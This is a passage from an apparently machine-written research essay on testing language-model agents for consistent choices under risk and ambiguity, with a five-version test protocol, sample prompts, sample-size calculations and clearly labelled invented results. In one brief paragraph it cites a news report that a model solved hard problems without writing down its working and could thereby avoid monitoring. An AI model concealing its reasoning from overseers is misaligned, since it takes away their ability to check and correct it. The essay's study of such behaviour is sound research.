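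The agreement is also loose, because Hosseini and colleagues looked for trends that hold across models. Two models could have moved in opposite directions without changing the overall conclusion. Asking several questions about a story also differs from making one decision in stages. Still, the result shows that a sequence of messages need not change a model's judgements, so a gap between versions 3 and 5 would need an explanation other than the number of turns.

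### Stated odds and records of outcomes

A single question can state that a gamble pays off 80% of the time, but an agent partway through a task more often has to estimate the odds from what has happened so far. The search agent, for example, sees a series of useful and useless results rather than a success rate. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested whether this difference matters by giving 20 models and 360 people in the US choices between two options, either with the odds stated or with a printed list of 20 or 100 past payoffs.

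The researchers compared each set of choices with those of an agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. When the odds were stated, models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much like this agent, while ordinary conversational models did not. When given a list of outcomes instead, all of the leading commercial models chose less like the agent. The change was modest for those that reason at length, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and large for the conversational ones. Nearly all open-weight models changed a lot, including those trained to reason. People, by contrast, chose more like the agent when they saw a list.

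A list of outcomes, however, doesn't give the same information as a stated probability. In an example from Ge and colleagues, an option that pays $100 with probability 0.7 appears as a list with 15 wins in 20, which is 75%. A careful reader of that list should value the option more than someone who sees the stated probability.

In the running example, suppose an agent finds £8 exactly as good as a 0.78 chance of £14. If it is told that the gamble pays off with probability 0.8, it should gamble. Suppose it is instead shown a list of 20 past plays. By chance, 37% of such lists will contain 15 or fewer wins, and an agent that treats the win rate in one of these lists as the true probability should take the £8. It would then choose differently in the two formats without being inconsistent.

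Showing exactly 16 wins in 20 helps, but may not be enough. An agent that starts by treating every probability as equally likely should estimate the chance of another win at 17/22, or about 0.77, which is still just below 0.78. With 80 wins in 100, the same calculation gives 0.79, and the agent should gamble. Ge and colleagues found that many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20, which they took as evidence that the length of the list was not the problem. The improvement also fits the simpler explanation that a longer list is a more accurate guide to the odds. A fairer comparison would match the proportions exactly and tell the agent that they are the true odds.

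Even then, the model has to count the payoffs. If a conversational model miscounts a list of 100, that is an error and not necessarily a change in its risk preferences.

### Preference, arithmetic or late information

A model might take the £8 when it meets a problem in stages but the £14 lottery when it sees a single choice for one of three reasons, not all of which are faults in the model. It may prefer one way of running a risk to another, it may have miscalculated the overall chances, or the staged version may have left out information it needed. Each explanation can be tested with its own control.

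| Possible cause | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Late information | Describe the whole problem before the first choice, in every version | The difference disappears |
| Arithmetic error | Add the multiplied probabilities to the staged description | The difference disappears, although the model had all the facts from the start |
| Different preference | Tell the model to maximise its average winnings | The difference disappears, although it had survived the other two controls |

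The five versions avoid the problem of late information as long as the prompt for version 3 describes the entire tree. The problem returns if the experimenter reveals the second stage only after the model survives the first. If the test has to run over several messages, a single message listing the pieces provides the comparison, as it did for Laban and Hayashi.

Printing the overall chances in version 4 removes the need to multiply, but it may also suggest that the model should decide by those numbers. A model with a real preference about stages could then stop acting on that preference. Separate runs can check whether the model is able to multiply the chances itself by asking for the overall chance of winning £14. If nearly every answer is 20%, the model can do the calculation, though it may not do it unless asked.

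Telling the model to maximise its average winnings replaces its own attitude to risk with a fixed goal. The gamble is then the right choice in every version, because it is worth an average of £11.20 against £8 once the initial risk has passed, and £2.80 against £2 beforehand. A model that still chooses differently across versions is making errors, while one that becomes consistent only under this instruction probably has a preference that depends on how the risk unfolds.

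Asking the model to explain its choice in the same run is a riskier way to find the cause, because the request can change the choice. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to maximising their average payoff, while asking for mathematical reasoning often undid part of that gain. Experimenters who want a model's reasons should therefore collect them in separate runs and compare its choices with and without the request.

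## Choosing decisions on which a model can fail

A language model can pass every test in the running example without being able to keep a plan. The option with the £14 prize has the higher average payoff both before and after the opening risk, so a model that maximises its average winnings takes it in all five versions. Such a model could forget its plan after surviving the opening risk, redo the calculation and make the same choice. Because its plan and its later preference never conflict, its choices don't show which it would follow if they did.

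### What models do when they know the odds

Many current models choose in roughly this way. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had fifteen OpenAI models choose between an even chance of winning 20 game tokens and a sure number of tokens from 5 to 15. They posed each choice 50 times and estimated each model's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum it treated as equal to the gamble. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble pays 10 on average, but the researchers count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. This is probably because a risk-neutral model that takes the sure 10 when the options tie switches from the gamble to the sure sum between 9 and 10.

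Most of the newest models also gave very steady answers. Rewording the question, adding an irrelevant sentence or swapping the order of the options barely moved the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Each of these changes moved Claude Opus 5's estimate by about 0.9 tokens, and showing it all the sums at once instead of one at a time moved it by 1.5. Opus 5 was the least stable of the four by the paper's own figures, although the text calls it the most stable. It was also more cautious than the others, and its successor, Opus 5.5, refused very often. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are both steadier and more neutral because they more often calculate the average payoffs and pick the larger.

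Those gambles all had even odds, whereas the running example uses probabilities of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.2. A model could be neutral at even odds and still give too much weight to small chances. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that when Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, reasoned before answering, it weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payoff was higher.

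Whether a model reasons seems to matter a great deal. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, the choices of leading reasoning models had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises its average payoff, while the correlation for conversational models was below 0.5. The conversational models' choices also depended strongly on the order of the options and on whether the question mentioned gains or losses. These models can therefore fail the five versions, but perhaps only because the safe option came first in one prompt and second in another. To rule this out, an experimenter has to pose every version in both orders.

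The split between reasoning models and other models was already visible in an earlier betting task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models bet on whether a coin was in a red or a blue box. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% of what they could, whether the odds were six to four or nine to one. GPT-4o usually staked less than half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro less than 30%.

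Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, got a different result with a different kind of question. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. All twelve were averse to risk, to differing degrees. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, which left no room to calculate, and the question stated each option's risk as a separate number, which may have led them to weigh it. Demanding an immediate answer could therefore make a model more likely to fail, but if the deployed agent reasons before it acts, the test would measure something else.

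A model's caution relative to other models is fairly stable across subjects. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models steer a drone, prioritise patients and invest money, and compared how dangerous each model judged a situation with how boldly it then acted. Five of the six kept nearly the same rank in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. A ranking doesn't give the sum at which a model is indifferent, so an experimenter has to measure that sum for each model, using the test's wording.

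### Adjusting the safe amount

To do this in the running example, the experimenter keeps the 0.8 chance of £14 and varies the safe amount in fresh runs of version 1 until the model gambles about half the time. A model that maximises its average winnings will switch from the gamble to the safe amount at £11.20, the gamble's average payoff, and a cautious model will switch at a lower amount.

This matters because an agent shows the common ratio effect only for some safe amounts. The earlier agent with invented weights values the gamble in version 1 at £7.70, so it switches at that amount. In version 5, its weights are 0.30 for the safer lottery and 0.26 for the riskier one, so it switches at £12.13, where 0.30 times the safe amount equals 0.26 × £14.

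| Safe amount | Version 1 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below £7.70 | Gamble | £14 lottery |
| £7.70 to £12.13 | Safe amount | £14 lottery |
| Above £12.13 | Safe amount | Safer lottery |

The £8 in the running example is barely inside the range where this agent's choice flips, and for other agents it falls outside. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated an agent that distorts probabilities moderately and gave it 3,645 combinations of prizes and chances. Its choice flipped in only 383 of them, and in all of those the safe prize was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's average payoff. In the running example the ratio is 8/11.2, or 0.71. By their formulas, the simulated agent would gamble in both versions at £8, and its choice would flip only for safe amounts between about £9.50 and £11.40.

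The best safe amount is therefore a little above the point of indifference in version 1, because at that point the model chooses more or less at random. The experimenter can also find the switching point in version 5 and pick a sum between the two points. The test then needs new runs, because a sum may have looked promising in the first set partly by luck.

Other features of the design also affect how often the common ratio effect appears. Blavatskyy and colleagues ran a statistical test on each of their 143 designs and found the effect in 59%, no effect in 30% and the reverse effect in 10%. People were more likely to show the effect when the safe prize was close to the larger one, which is another reason to raise the £8. The scaling factor in the running example is 0.25, which is also the median in these designs. Cutting it to 0.01 would raise the chance that a person shows the effect by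 about 13 percentage points. Describing lotteries as plain probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, raised that chance by about 21 points. Large prizes made the effect more common when they were imaginary and rarer when they were real. A model's prizes are nearly always imaginary, so an experimenter can make them any size, though a model may not react to their size as people do.

None of this will make every model fail. An agent whose preferences fit expected utility switches at the same sum in versions 1 and 5, so no safe amount lies between its two switching points. This holds whether the agent is cautious or maximises its average winnings. So making a model more cautious, for instance by telling it that it is afraid, would not by itself create a conflict between its plan and its later preference. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to feel fear, it almost never gambled,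 which leaves nothing to test.

### Random choice that looks like inconsistency

An experimenter who avoids easy decisions may choose ones so close that random slips make a consistent agent appear to fail. Under the logit rule, an agent that otherwise follows expected utility picks the safe option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the utility gap in that option's favour, measured in units of the agent's noise. With a gap of 2, it picks the safe option 88% of the time. In version 5, the gap is a quarter as large and the rate falls to 62%.

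| Version | Gap the agent considers | Share of runs with the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain choice | 2 | 88% |
| 2. After the risk | 2 | 88% |
| 3. Before the risk | 0.5, or 2 if it sets the opening risk aside | 62%, or 88% |
| 4. Two-stage lotteries | 0.5, or 2 if it sets the opening risk aside | 62%, or 88% |
| 5. One-stage lotteries | 0.5 | 62% |

Noise of this kind doesn't distort the comparison between versions 1 and 2, because the gap is the same in both. But it creates a false failure, a drop of 26 percentage points, at whichever later step the agent starts to weigh the overall chances. Pairing single runs of versions 2 and 3 would exaggerate the failure further, because the two choices would differ in 41% of pairs even though the agent's preference never changed.

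A change in which option the majority chooses is safer evidence than a change in the rate alone, because noise can pull a rate towards 50% but not past it. In the 1998 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues, the rate rose from 38% in the plain choice to 57% in the choice made before the risk. Noise could explain the rise up to 50%, which is most of it.

Choosing a safe amount near the point of indifference also helps. With a gap of 0.2, the agent takes the safe option in 55% of runs, and with a gap of 0.05 it does so in 51%, so the false drop is only about 4 points. But a true majority of 55% is hard to tell from an even split without a great many runs. A more reliable method is to try several safe amounts in each version and compare the amounts at which the model's choices cross 50%. Versions 3 to 5 reduce the gap to a quarter of its size, so logit noise makes the switch more gradual, but it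 doesn't move the crossing point for an agent that follows expected utility, because the gap at that point is zero in every version.

Buchanan and Foster point out that when a model answers with a single token, the unit of text it produces at each step, the usual way of sampling that token follows the logit rule exactly. The model gives each possible token a score, and the gap *g* is the difference between two scores divided by the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can read the scores directly instead of estimating a rate from many runs. Noise alone would produce a gap that shrinks from 2 to 0.5 between versions 1 and 5, but a gap that changes sign is a real reversal.

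Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another position could change its score, so the experimenter should average over both orders. If a model reasons before answering, most of the randomness is in the reasoning it writes, which the scores for the final letter don't capture. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because the model then picks the higher-scoring option every time, and even a tiny gap looks like a firm preference.

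### Asking for a price instead of a choice

Some economists respond to the noise problem by asking people for valuations instead of choices. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) asked 900 online participants for the safe prize that would make them indifferent between the two options, once with the original probabilities and once with the scaled-down ones. A person who follows expected utility should name the same prize both times. They found no evidence of a systematic preference behind the common ratio effect.

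Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort prices too. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the money it receives. The gamble in version 1 then has a utility of 0.8 × √14 = 2.99, the same as a sure £8.96. If the agent's estimate is equally likely to be 0.15 too high or too low, it names £9.88 or £8.08, an average of £8.98. In version 5 the utilities are a quarter as large, so the same error has four times the effect on the price. The agent names £12.91 or £5.73, an average of £9.32. An experimenter comparing the averages would see a small common ratio effect in an agent that has none. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with suitable noise and enough caution, an agent that follows expected utility could produce any pair of average prices. Counting how often one price exceeds the other is more reliable than averaging, but it can still mislead if the agent misjudges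 probabilities at random.

Their preferred test is whether the majority choice flips, which they show to be unbiased under most standard models of noise. It also detected real violations in 9,727 of 10,000 simulated experiments on an agent that distorts probabilities. A more lenient standard, which allows any pattern that some form of noise could explain, detected them in three.

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from which prizes and probabilities the experimenters used. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues had collected, 10% of the problems showed the effect and 10% showed its reverse, whereas 41% of the 143 earlier designs had shown the effect. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later mapped people's preferences across a wide range of prizes and probabilities in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common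 Consequence Preferences*, and found patterns that the leading alternatives to expected utility don't explain. An experimenter therefore can't rely on theory to predict which values will make a language model's choices flip, and has to search for them.

### Urns with unknown odds

If a model follows expected utility whenever it knows the odds, testing it requires a decision in which some odds are unknown. The economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed one in 1961. An urn holds 30 balls, of which 10 are yellow and the other 20 are blue or green in an unknown mix. A person makes two separate bets on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. The table shows the payoffs from *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* (Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort, 2009).

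| Bet | Yellow drawn | Blue drawn | Green drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: yellow | €4 | €0 | €0 |
| First choice: blue | €0 | €4 | €0 |
| Second choice: yellow or green | €4 | €0 | €4 |
| Second choice: blue or green | €0 | €4 | €4 |

Many people bet on yellow in the first choice and on "blue or green" in the second. Both bets have known chances of winning, 10 in 30 and 20 in 30. But no single estimate of the number of blue balls justifies both bets, because the first makes sense if there are fewer than 10 and the second if there are more than 10. People who choose this way are *ambiguity-averse*, meaning they prefer known odds to unknown ones.

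In the two-stage form, the person learns that the ball is not green and chooses again. In both cases, the remaining choice is between a bet on yellow and a bet on blue. Someone who ignores the closed-off branch will pick the same colour both times, while someone who keeps to their earlier bets will pick yellow in the first case and blue in the second. An ambiguity-averse person must therefore give up either plan-keeping or branch independence.

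Dominiak and colleagues tested 90 people in Mannheim and analysed 84, excluding six who had no confidence in at least one of their choices. Of the 46 who were ambiguity-averse, 35 broke only plan-keeping, 6 broke only branch independence and 5 broke both. Part of this imbalance comes from the design, because someone who chose at random after the signal would break plan-keeping three times in four and branch independence half the time. The 87% who broke plan-keeping are therefore less surprising than the 24% who broke branch independence. The signal was also imaginary, since people filled in all their bets on one sheet before anyone drew a ball.

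### A bag of odd and even cards

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, gave people a real signal. They used a bag of 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half contained 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, in an unknown mix that was the same in both halves. A participant who did not know how the bets worked had chosen the mix. The others bet on one colour for an odd card and one for an even card, with a prize of €10.

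Before the signal, a person can get known odds by betting on blue if the card is odd and yellow if it is even. If each half has 40 blue cards, this bet wins on 40 odd cards and 27 even ones. If each half has 10, it wins on 10 and 57. The total is always 67 out of 200, one more than betting on red for both odd and even cards. The extra winning card is worth 5 cents on average, so an ambiguity-averse person should choose this pair of bets over red.

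The experimenter then announced whether the card was odd or even and let people choose again. If the card was odd, a bet on blue would win on an unknown number of 100 cards, whereas red would win on 33. Someone who dislikes unknown odds and ignores the closed-off branch now prefers red, contrary to the earlier bet. People had also made an ordinary bet on one colour from a separate bag with a similar mix. The bets made before the signal, after it, and with no history match versions 3, 2 and 1 of the running example. The bets don't show whether people foresaw their change of mind, because nobody had told them they would choose twice.

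| | Ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| People, out of 157 | 51 | 66 |
| Broke plan-keeping | 47% | 21% |
| Broke branch independence | 26% | 21% |

The ambiguity-neutral group indicates roughly how often people are inconsistent for reasons other than ambiguity aversion. Compared with that group, ambiguity-averse people failed to keep their plans much more often but violated branch independence only a little more often. The 47% probably understates the conflict, because 19 of the 51 bet on red in both cases from the start. Red was a slightly worse bet, but people who chose it had no reason to switch later. Of the 22 ambiguity-averse people who began with the blue and yellow combination, 17 switched to red after the signal and only 4 kept their bet.

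Switching is not clearly a mistake. A bet on blue was attractive because it was half of a combination with known odds, and the signal breaks up that combination. Bradley and Stefánsson defend changing one's bets in such cases.

### Adapting the bag for a language model

A model can maximise its average payoff when it knows the odds and still avoid bets with unknown odds. Tak and colleagues found this in Qwen3-4B, which showed a substantial preference for a bet with a known 50% chance of winning over one with an unknown chance, although the researchers had matched the average payoffs. But when two options are worth the same, choosing the known odds may only be a habit for breaking ties. Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore made avoiding unknown odds slightly reduce the average payoff. An experimenter could increase that reduction step by step to measure how much a model will give up to avoid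 unknown odds.

A model that calculates also needs more careful wording than a person does. Bleichrodt and colleagues told people that the number of blue cards in the ordinary bag was between 1 and 67. A model that treats every number in that range as equally likely will expect 34 blue cards and 33 yellow ones, and bet on blue for a reason unrelated to ambiguity. A range from 0 to 67 removes this bias. The experimenter should also swap the names of the colours between runs, and may do better with odd and even cards than with Ellsberg's urn, which a model is likely to recognise from its training.

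The bag can also test one-shot equivalence. Instead of naming colours, the prompt can offer a choice between a bet that wins on 67 of 200 cards and one that wins on 66. A model that takes the 67 but bets on red for both odd and even cards has probably failed to account for the fact that blue and yellow together give known odds. More than a quarter of the people in the experiment made that bet on red, even though all had passed a comprehension test that explained the combination. In separate runs, the experimenter can ask the model how many cards each pair of bets would win on. If it answers correctly and still bets on red, arithmetic is not the cause.

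## A test protocol for language model agents

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run all five versions of a decision on one language model. Tak and colleagues came close by testing whether models obey the axioms of expected utility, including independence, but their test covers only versions 1 and 5. The protocol proposed below is meant to find the step at which a model's choice changes. It takes its basic design from the 1998 experiment by Cubitt and colleagues and most of its controls from studies of language models.

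### One choice per run

Paying each person for a single choice makes an experiment expensive. In the bygones experiment, Cubitt and colleagues recruited 377 people and obtained 144 choices. They accepted the cost because paying for every answer lets early winnings affect later choices, and paying for one answer picked at random changes the decision being tested.

Suppose an experimenter asks each person four questions and pays for one of them, picked at random. A person's answer to the plain choice (version 1) then affects their payment only with probability 0.25. This makes the plain choice very similar to version 3, in which the person chooses an option that they will receive only with probability 0.25. The answers would still be usable if people treated versions 1 and 3 alike, but the experiment has to test whether they do.

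Each fresh run of a language model can stand in for a person who has faced only one question, so it is easy to collect one choice per subject. Sun and colleagues also reset the model's memory between trials when they measured attitudes to risk. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested each person on more than one version of the decision, so earlier answers could influence later ones. Fresh runs avoid that influence while still testing the same model on every version.

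However, 400 runs of a model all come from one subject, so they can establish how that model responds to those prompts, but not how models in general respond. And because the model makes only one choice in each run, the results can't show whether the runs in which it would drop a plan are also the ones in which it would fail to reduce a lottery.

Version 2 is also more efficient to run with a model than with people. Most of the people who faced an opening risk in the bygones experiment lost and never reached the choice. With a model, software can make the draw first and start a run only if the model survives, so the statement in the prompt that it has survived is true.

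### Running the test

1. Calibrate the safe amount in separate runs, so that the model is close to indifferent in the plain choice but leans towards the safe option.
2. Fix the model version, the system prompt, the temperature and the amount of reasoning. Write down which comparisons the test will make before collecting any data.
3. Assign each fresh run to one version at random. Run the versions side by side, so that an unannounced change to the model affects all of them.
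4. Write about ten wordings of the scenario, each in all five versions.
5. Within each wording, swap the labels of the two options and the order in which they appear. Ten wordings with four arrangements each give ten runs per arrangement if there are 400 runs per version.
6. Pad version 1 with neutral text as long as version 2's account of the opening risk.
7. In other runs, ask for the overall chance of winning £14.
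8. In other runs again, collect plans, forecasts and decisions about paid commitments.
9. Count refusals and unusable answers separately for each version.

The ten wordings guard against a result that depends on one phrasing, but they complicate the statistics. Bose warns that repeated calls grouped by item and condition are not independent samples. If wording accounts for just 5% of the variation in a model's choices, 400 runs spread over ten wordings provide about as much information as 136 independent runs. The experimenter can remove the part of this variation that the versions share by using the same wordings in every version and comparing the versions within each wording.

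Unusable answers can bias a comparison if they don't occur at random. Suppose a model refuses to gamble on principle in version 5, where the options look like lottery tickets, but not in version 3. The gap between those versions would then partly reflect which runs are missing. Xiao and Yu dealt with missing answers by calculating the best and worst cases. In an experiment on the order of search results, 74 of 400 runs of Claude Fable 5 gave no usable response. The estimated effect was 9.6 percentage points, but it could have been anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5, depending on what the missing runs would have shown.

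A model that answers at once may still have multiplied the chances. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. Problems that hard would take good competition students an estimated 40 minutes, and multiplying 0.25 by 0.8 is much easier.

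### Prompts for versions 2 and 3

A prompt for version 2 could read:

> A computer drew a number from 1 to 100. Any number above 25 would have ended this task and left you with nothing. The number was 25 or lower, so the task continues.
>
> Choose one of these options:
>
> K: You receive £8.
>
> T: The computer draws another number from 1 to 100. You receive £14 if it is 80 or lower, and nothing if it is above 80.
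>
> Reply with K or T.

Version 3 keeps the same options and changes only the timing:

> A computer will draw a number from 1 to 100. If the number is above 25, this task will end and you will receive nothing. If the number is 25 or lower, the task will continue and you will get the option you choose now. You will not be able to change your choice.
>
> Choose one of these options:
>
> K: You receive £8.
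>
> T: The computer draws another number from 1 to 100. You receive £14 if it is 80 or lower, and nothing if it is above 80.
>
> Reply with K or T.

The opening paragraph of version 1 could say that the computer drew a number to decide where to store the record of the task, and that this number has no effect on what the model receives. Both versions would then describe a similar draw at about the same length, but in version 1 no branch has closed. Without this padding, a difference in results between versions 1 and 2 could come from version 2's longer prompt.

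A resolute model has no plan to keep in this version 2 prompt, because the prompt describes the risk only after it has passed. The test therefore also needs a two-message form. The first message describes the whole tree before the draw, and the second reports that the model has survived and gives it the choice. If the model gambles more often in the two-message form than in the one-message form, describing the choice in advance has changed its behaviour, as it would for a resolute agent.

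### Plans, forecasts and paid commitments

A plan has to be written down before it can be tested. In an experiment described in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten options. The text was the same in every run at that point, so no run contained a particular choice, and the later answers were spread over the ten options. When the researchers wrote a choice into the context, the model assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%. So telling a model to "make a plan in your head" may create no plan, at least if the model does no reasoning before the next question.

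Deleting a written plan without a trace is no test either. The model then receives exactly the text it would have received if it had never planned, whereas a person who loses their notes may still remember them. A deleted plan needs a placeholder. That suggests these conditions, all based on the two-message form of version 2:

- **No plan:** the model reads about the tree, but nobody asks what it intends to do.
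- **Plan in view:** the model writes its plan before the draw and can still see it when it chooses.
- **Plan cleared:** a line in place of the plan states that the software has removed it.
- **Plan as a note:** the prompt contains the plan, which it attributes to the model in half of the runs and to a previous assistant in the other half.

The experimenter then compares runs in which the model planned to gamble with runs in which it made no plan. With people this comparison would be confounded, because those who plan to gamble may simply like gambling more. Runs of one model on the same prompt differ only in their randomly sampled text. If 42% of runs gamble without a plan and 80% do so after planning to, the plan, or the reasoning the model wrote with it, caused the increase. If the rate drops back to 42% when the plan is cleared, the model keeps plans only while they are in its context.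 If the note has the same effect whoever it is credited to, the model is following advice in its context, and it makes no difference that the plan is its own.

Copying could produce the same 80%, because a model that has written "I will choose T" may write T again without considering the options. The experimenter can check for this by changing the labels after the draw, so that T now stands for the £8. A model that keeps its plan will then switch letters.

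Forecasts need a similar precaution. Cubitt and colleagues asked people eliminated by the opening risk what they would have chosen, but left those answers out of their analysis of people's reasons because people may predict their own choices badly. A model's forecasts are easier to check, because the experimenter can ask what the model will choose if it survives the risk and compare the answers with its choices in separate runs without a forecast question. Comparing a forecast with a later choice in the same conversation would be a weaker check, since the model could repeat its forecast.

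The paid commitment lets the model lock in the gamble before the draw for £1, taken from the £14 if it wins. Only a sophisticated agent should want this. Some models may accept any offer that sounds prudent, so other runs should offer to lock in the £8 for the same fee. None of the agents described earlier has a reason to buy that, because each either wants the gamble or will take the £8 for free. If a model buys both, it is responding to how the offers sound, and its purchases are not evidence of foresight.

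### What replaces money

Imaginary money is the simplest prize to offer a model. It seems good enough for showing the common ratio effect in people. Cubitt and colleagues measured the effect with imaginary prizes and cited earlier experiments in which real payment made no qualitative difference. Researchers cannot compare real and imaginary payment in a model that has no use for money.

The test requires the model's choices to respond to the amounts in a stable way, even if the model doesn't want £14 as a person does. Calibration will show whether its choices respond this way. If raising the safe amount from £5 to £11 doesn't make the model take it more often, something other than the prizes is driving its choices, and the five versions will measure that instead.

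An evaluator can also have the model choose for somebody else. Fish and colleagues asked models to pick between payments on behalf of a user, which is closer to how people use them. The model may then choose what it thinks a careful adviser would recommend, which could differ from what it would choose if told the money was its own. The adviser's choice is the relevant one for predicting how an agent will handle a user's risks. Either framing works if all five versions use the same one.

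An instruction to maximise the average payoff can't be the incentive, because it replaces the model's own attitude to risk. It belongs in separate runs that check competence, which is how Fish and colleagues used a stated interest rate.

### An example with invented results

In this invented example, an evaluator has calibrated the safe amount for a model and collected 400 usable runs of each version. The model takes the riskier option in 40% of runs of version 1, 42% of version 2, 60% of version 3, 61% of version 4 and 75% of version 5.

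The total change from version 1 to version 5 is the sum of the changes at each step. If *r*₁ to *r*₅ are the five rates, then:

*r*₅ − *r*₁ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) + (*r*₃ − *r*₂) + (*r*₄ − *r*₃) + (*r*₅ − *r*₄)

| Step | What it tests | Gap in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Branch independence | 2 | −5 to 9 |
| 2 to 3 | Plan-keeping (timing independence) | 18 | 11 to 25 |
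| 3 to 4 | One choice in place of a staged problem | 1 | −6 to 8 |
| 4 to 5 | Reduction | 14 | 8 to 20 |
| 1 to 5 | Common ratio effect | 35 | 29 to 41 |

Each gap has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For the step from version 2 to version 3, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58/400 + 0.60 × 0.40/400) = 0.068.

Comparing only versions 1 and 5 would have shown a 35-point common ratio effect without explaining it. Of those points, 18 appear when the timing changes and 14 when the probabilities are multiplied and merged. Closed-off branches seem to contribute little.

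Of the two large gaps, the 18-point one between versions 2 and 3 is more convincing. A clear majority of choices are safe in version 2 and a clear majority are gambles in version 3, and noise that pulls choices towards an even split can't produce that reversal. In versions 4 and 5 most choices are gambles, so a model with the same preference in both could produce the 14-point gap by choosing less randomly when it sees the one-stage lotteries in version 5. Under the logit rule, its noise would have to be about two and a half times smaller there. Comparing the safe amounts at which choices cross 50% in each version would help to settle whether the preference changed or only the noise.

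The gap between versions 2 and 3 fits a naive agent and a sophisticated one equally well. Suppose that in 59% of another 400 runs, the model forecasts that it will gamble if it survives. That is close to the rate at which it chooses in advance to gamble and far from the 42% rate at which it actually gambles after surviving, so its forecasts fail to predict the change in its choices. If it also declines to pay for a commitment, it behaves like a naive agent.

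Neighbouring gaps share a version, so their errors are linked. If chance pushed the rate in version 3 up by 3 points, the gap before it would be 3 points too big and the gap after it 3 points too small. An evaluator who sees a large positive gap followed by a large negative one should repeat the version they share before trying to explain either gap.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest gap that the evaluator wants to detect. For rates near 50%, a standard formula for the number of runs per version is:

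*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × 0.5 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true gap as a fraction, *a* is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and *b* is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a 10-point gap, *n* is 2.80² × 0.5/0.01, or about 390.

The protocol makes four comparisons between neighbouring versions, and each could produce a false alarm by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by four, which raises *a* to 2.50 and *n* to about 560.

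| True gap | Runs per version, one comparison | Runs per version, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 2,230 |
| 10 points | 390 | 560 |
| 20 points | 100 | 140 |

The 400 runs in the invented example would therefore be slightly too few. With the correction, each margin grows from about 7 points to about 9. The gaps of 18 and 14 points still exceed the margin, but the test would detect a true 10-point gap only about 63% of the time. Xiao and Yu used Holm's method, which is less strict. It tests the clearest result at a quarter of 5%, the next at a third of 5%, and so on, stopping when a result fails.

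Showing that a model has no problem at some step takes more runs than finding a problem. The 2-point gap between versions 1 and 2 is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval extends to 9 points. Xiao and Yu accepted two conditions as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lay within 5 points of zero. Here that interval runs from about −4 to 8, so the result fails this standard. If there were truly no gap, the evaluator would need about 1,700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of meeting it.

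These samples are large by the standards of experiments on people. With about 50 people in each group, as in the bygones experiment, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is nearly 20 percentage points. Running each of the five versions 560 times on a model takes 2,800 short exchanges, plus those for calibration and the extra conditions.

### A research agent with a search budget

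A model's answers to questions about gambles may not match how it handles risk in a task. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, found that 15 standard instruments for measuring preferences did not consistently predict how language models behaved in three games about shared resources. Behavioural models fitted to one game predicted behaviour in the others to some extent. The games were about cooperation, not lotteries, but the result is a good reason to repeat the five versions in a setting where the agent acts.

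Suppose a research agent has 20 questions to answer, each of which takes exactly one search. Its prize is an allowance of searches.

| Version | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1. Plain choice | Calls a tool to pick an allowance: 8 searches for sure, or 14 with probability 0.8 and otherwise none |
| 2. After the risk | Requests access to the database, which succeeds with probability 0.25 and otherwise ends the job. Once it has access, it picks an allowance |
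| 3. Before the risk | Names the allowance in its request for access |
| 4. Two-stage lotteries | Picks one of two packages, each described as a request followed by an allowance. The software carries out both stages |
| 5. One-stage lotteries | Picks one of two packages: 8 searches with probability 0.25, or 14 with probability 0.2 |

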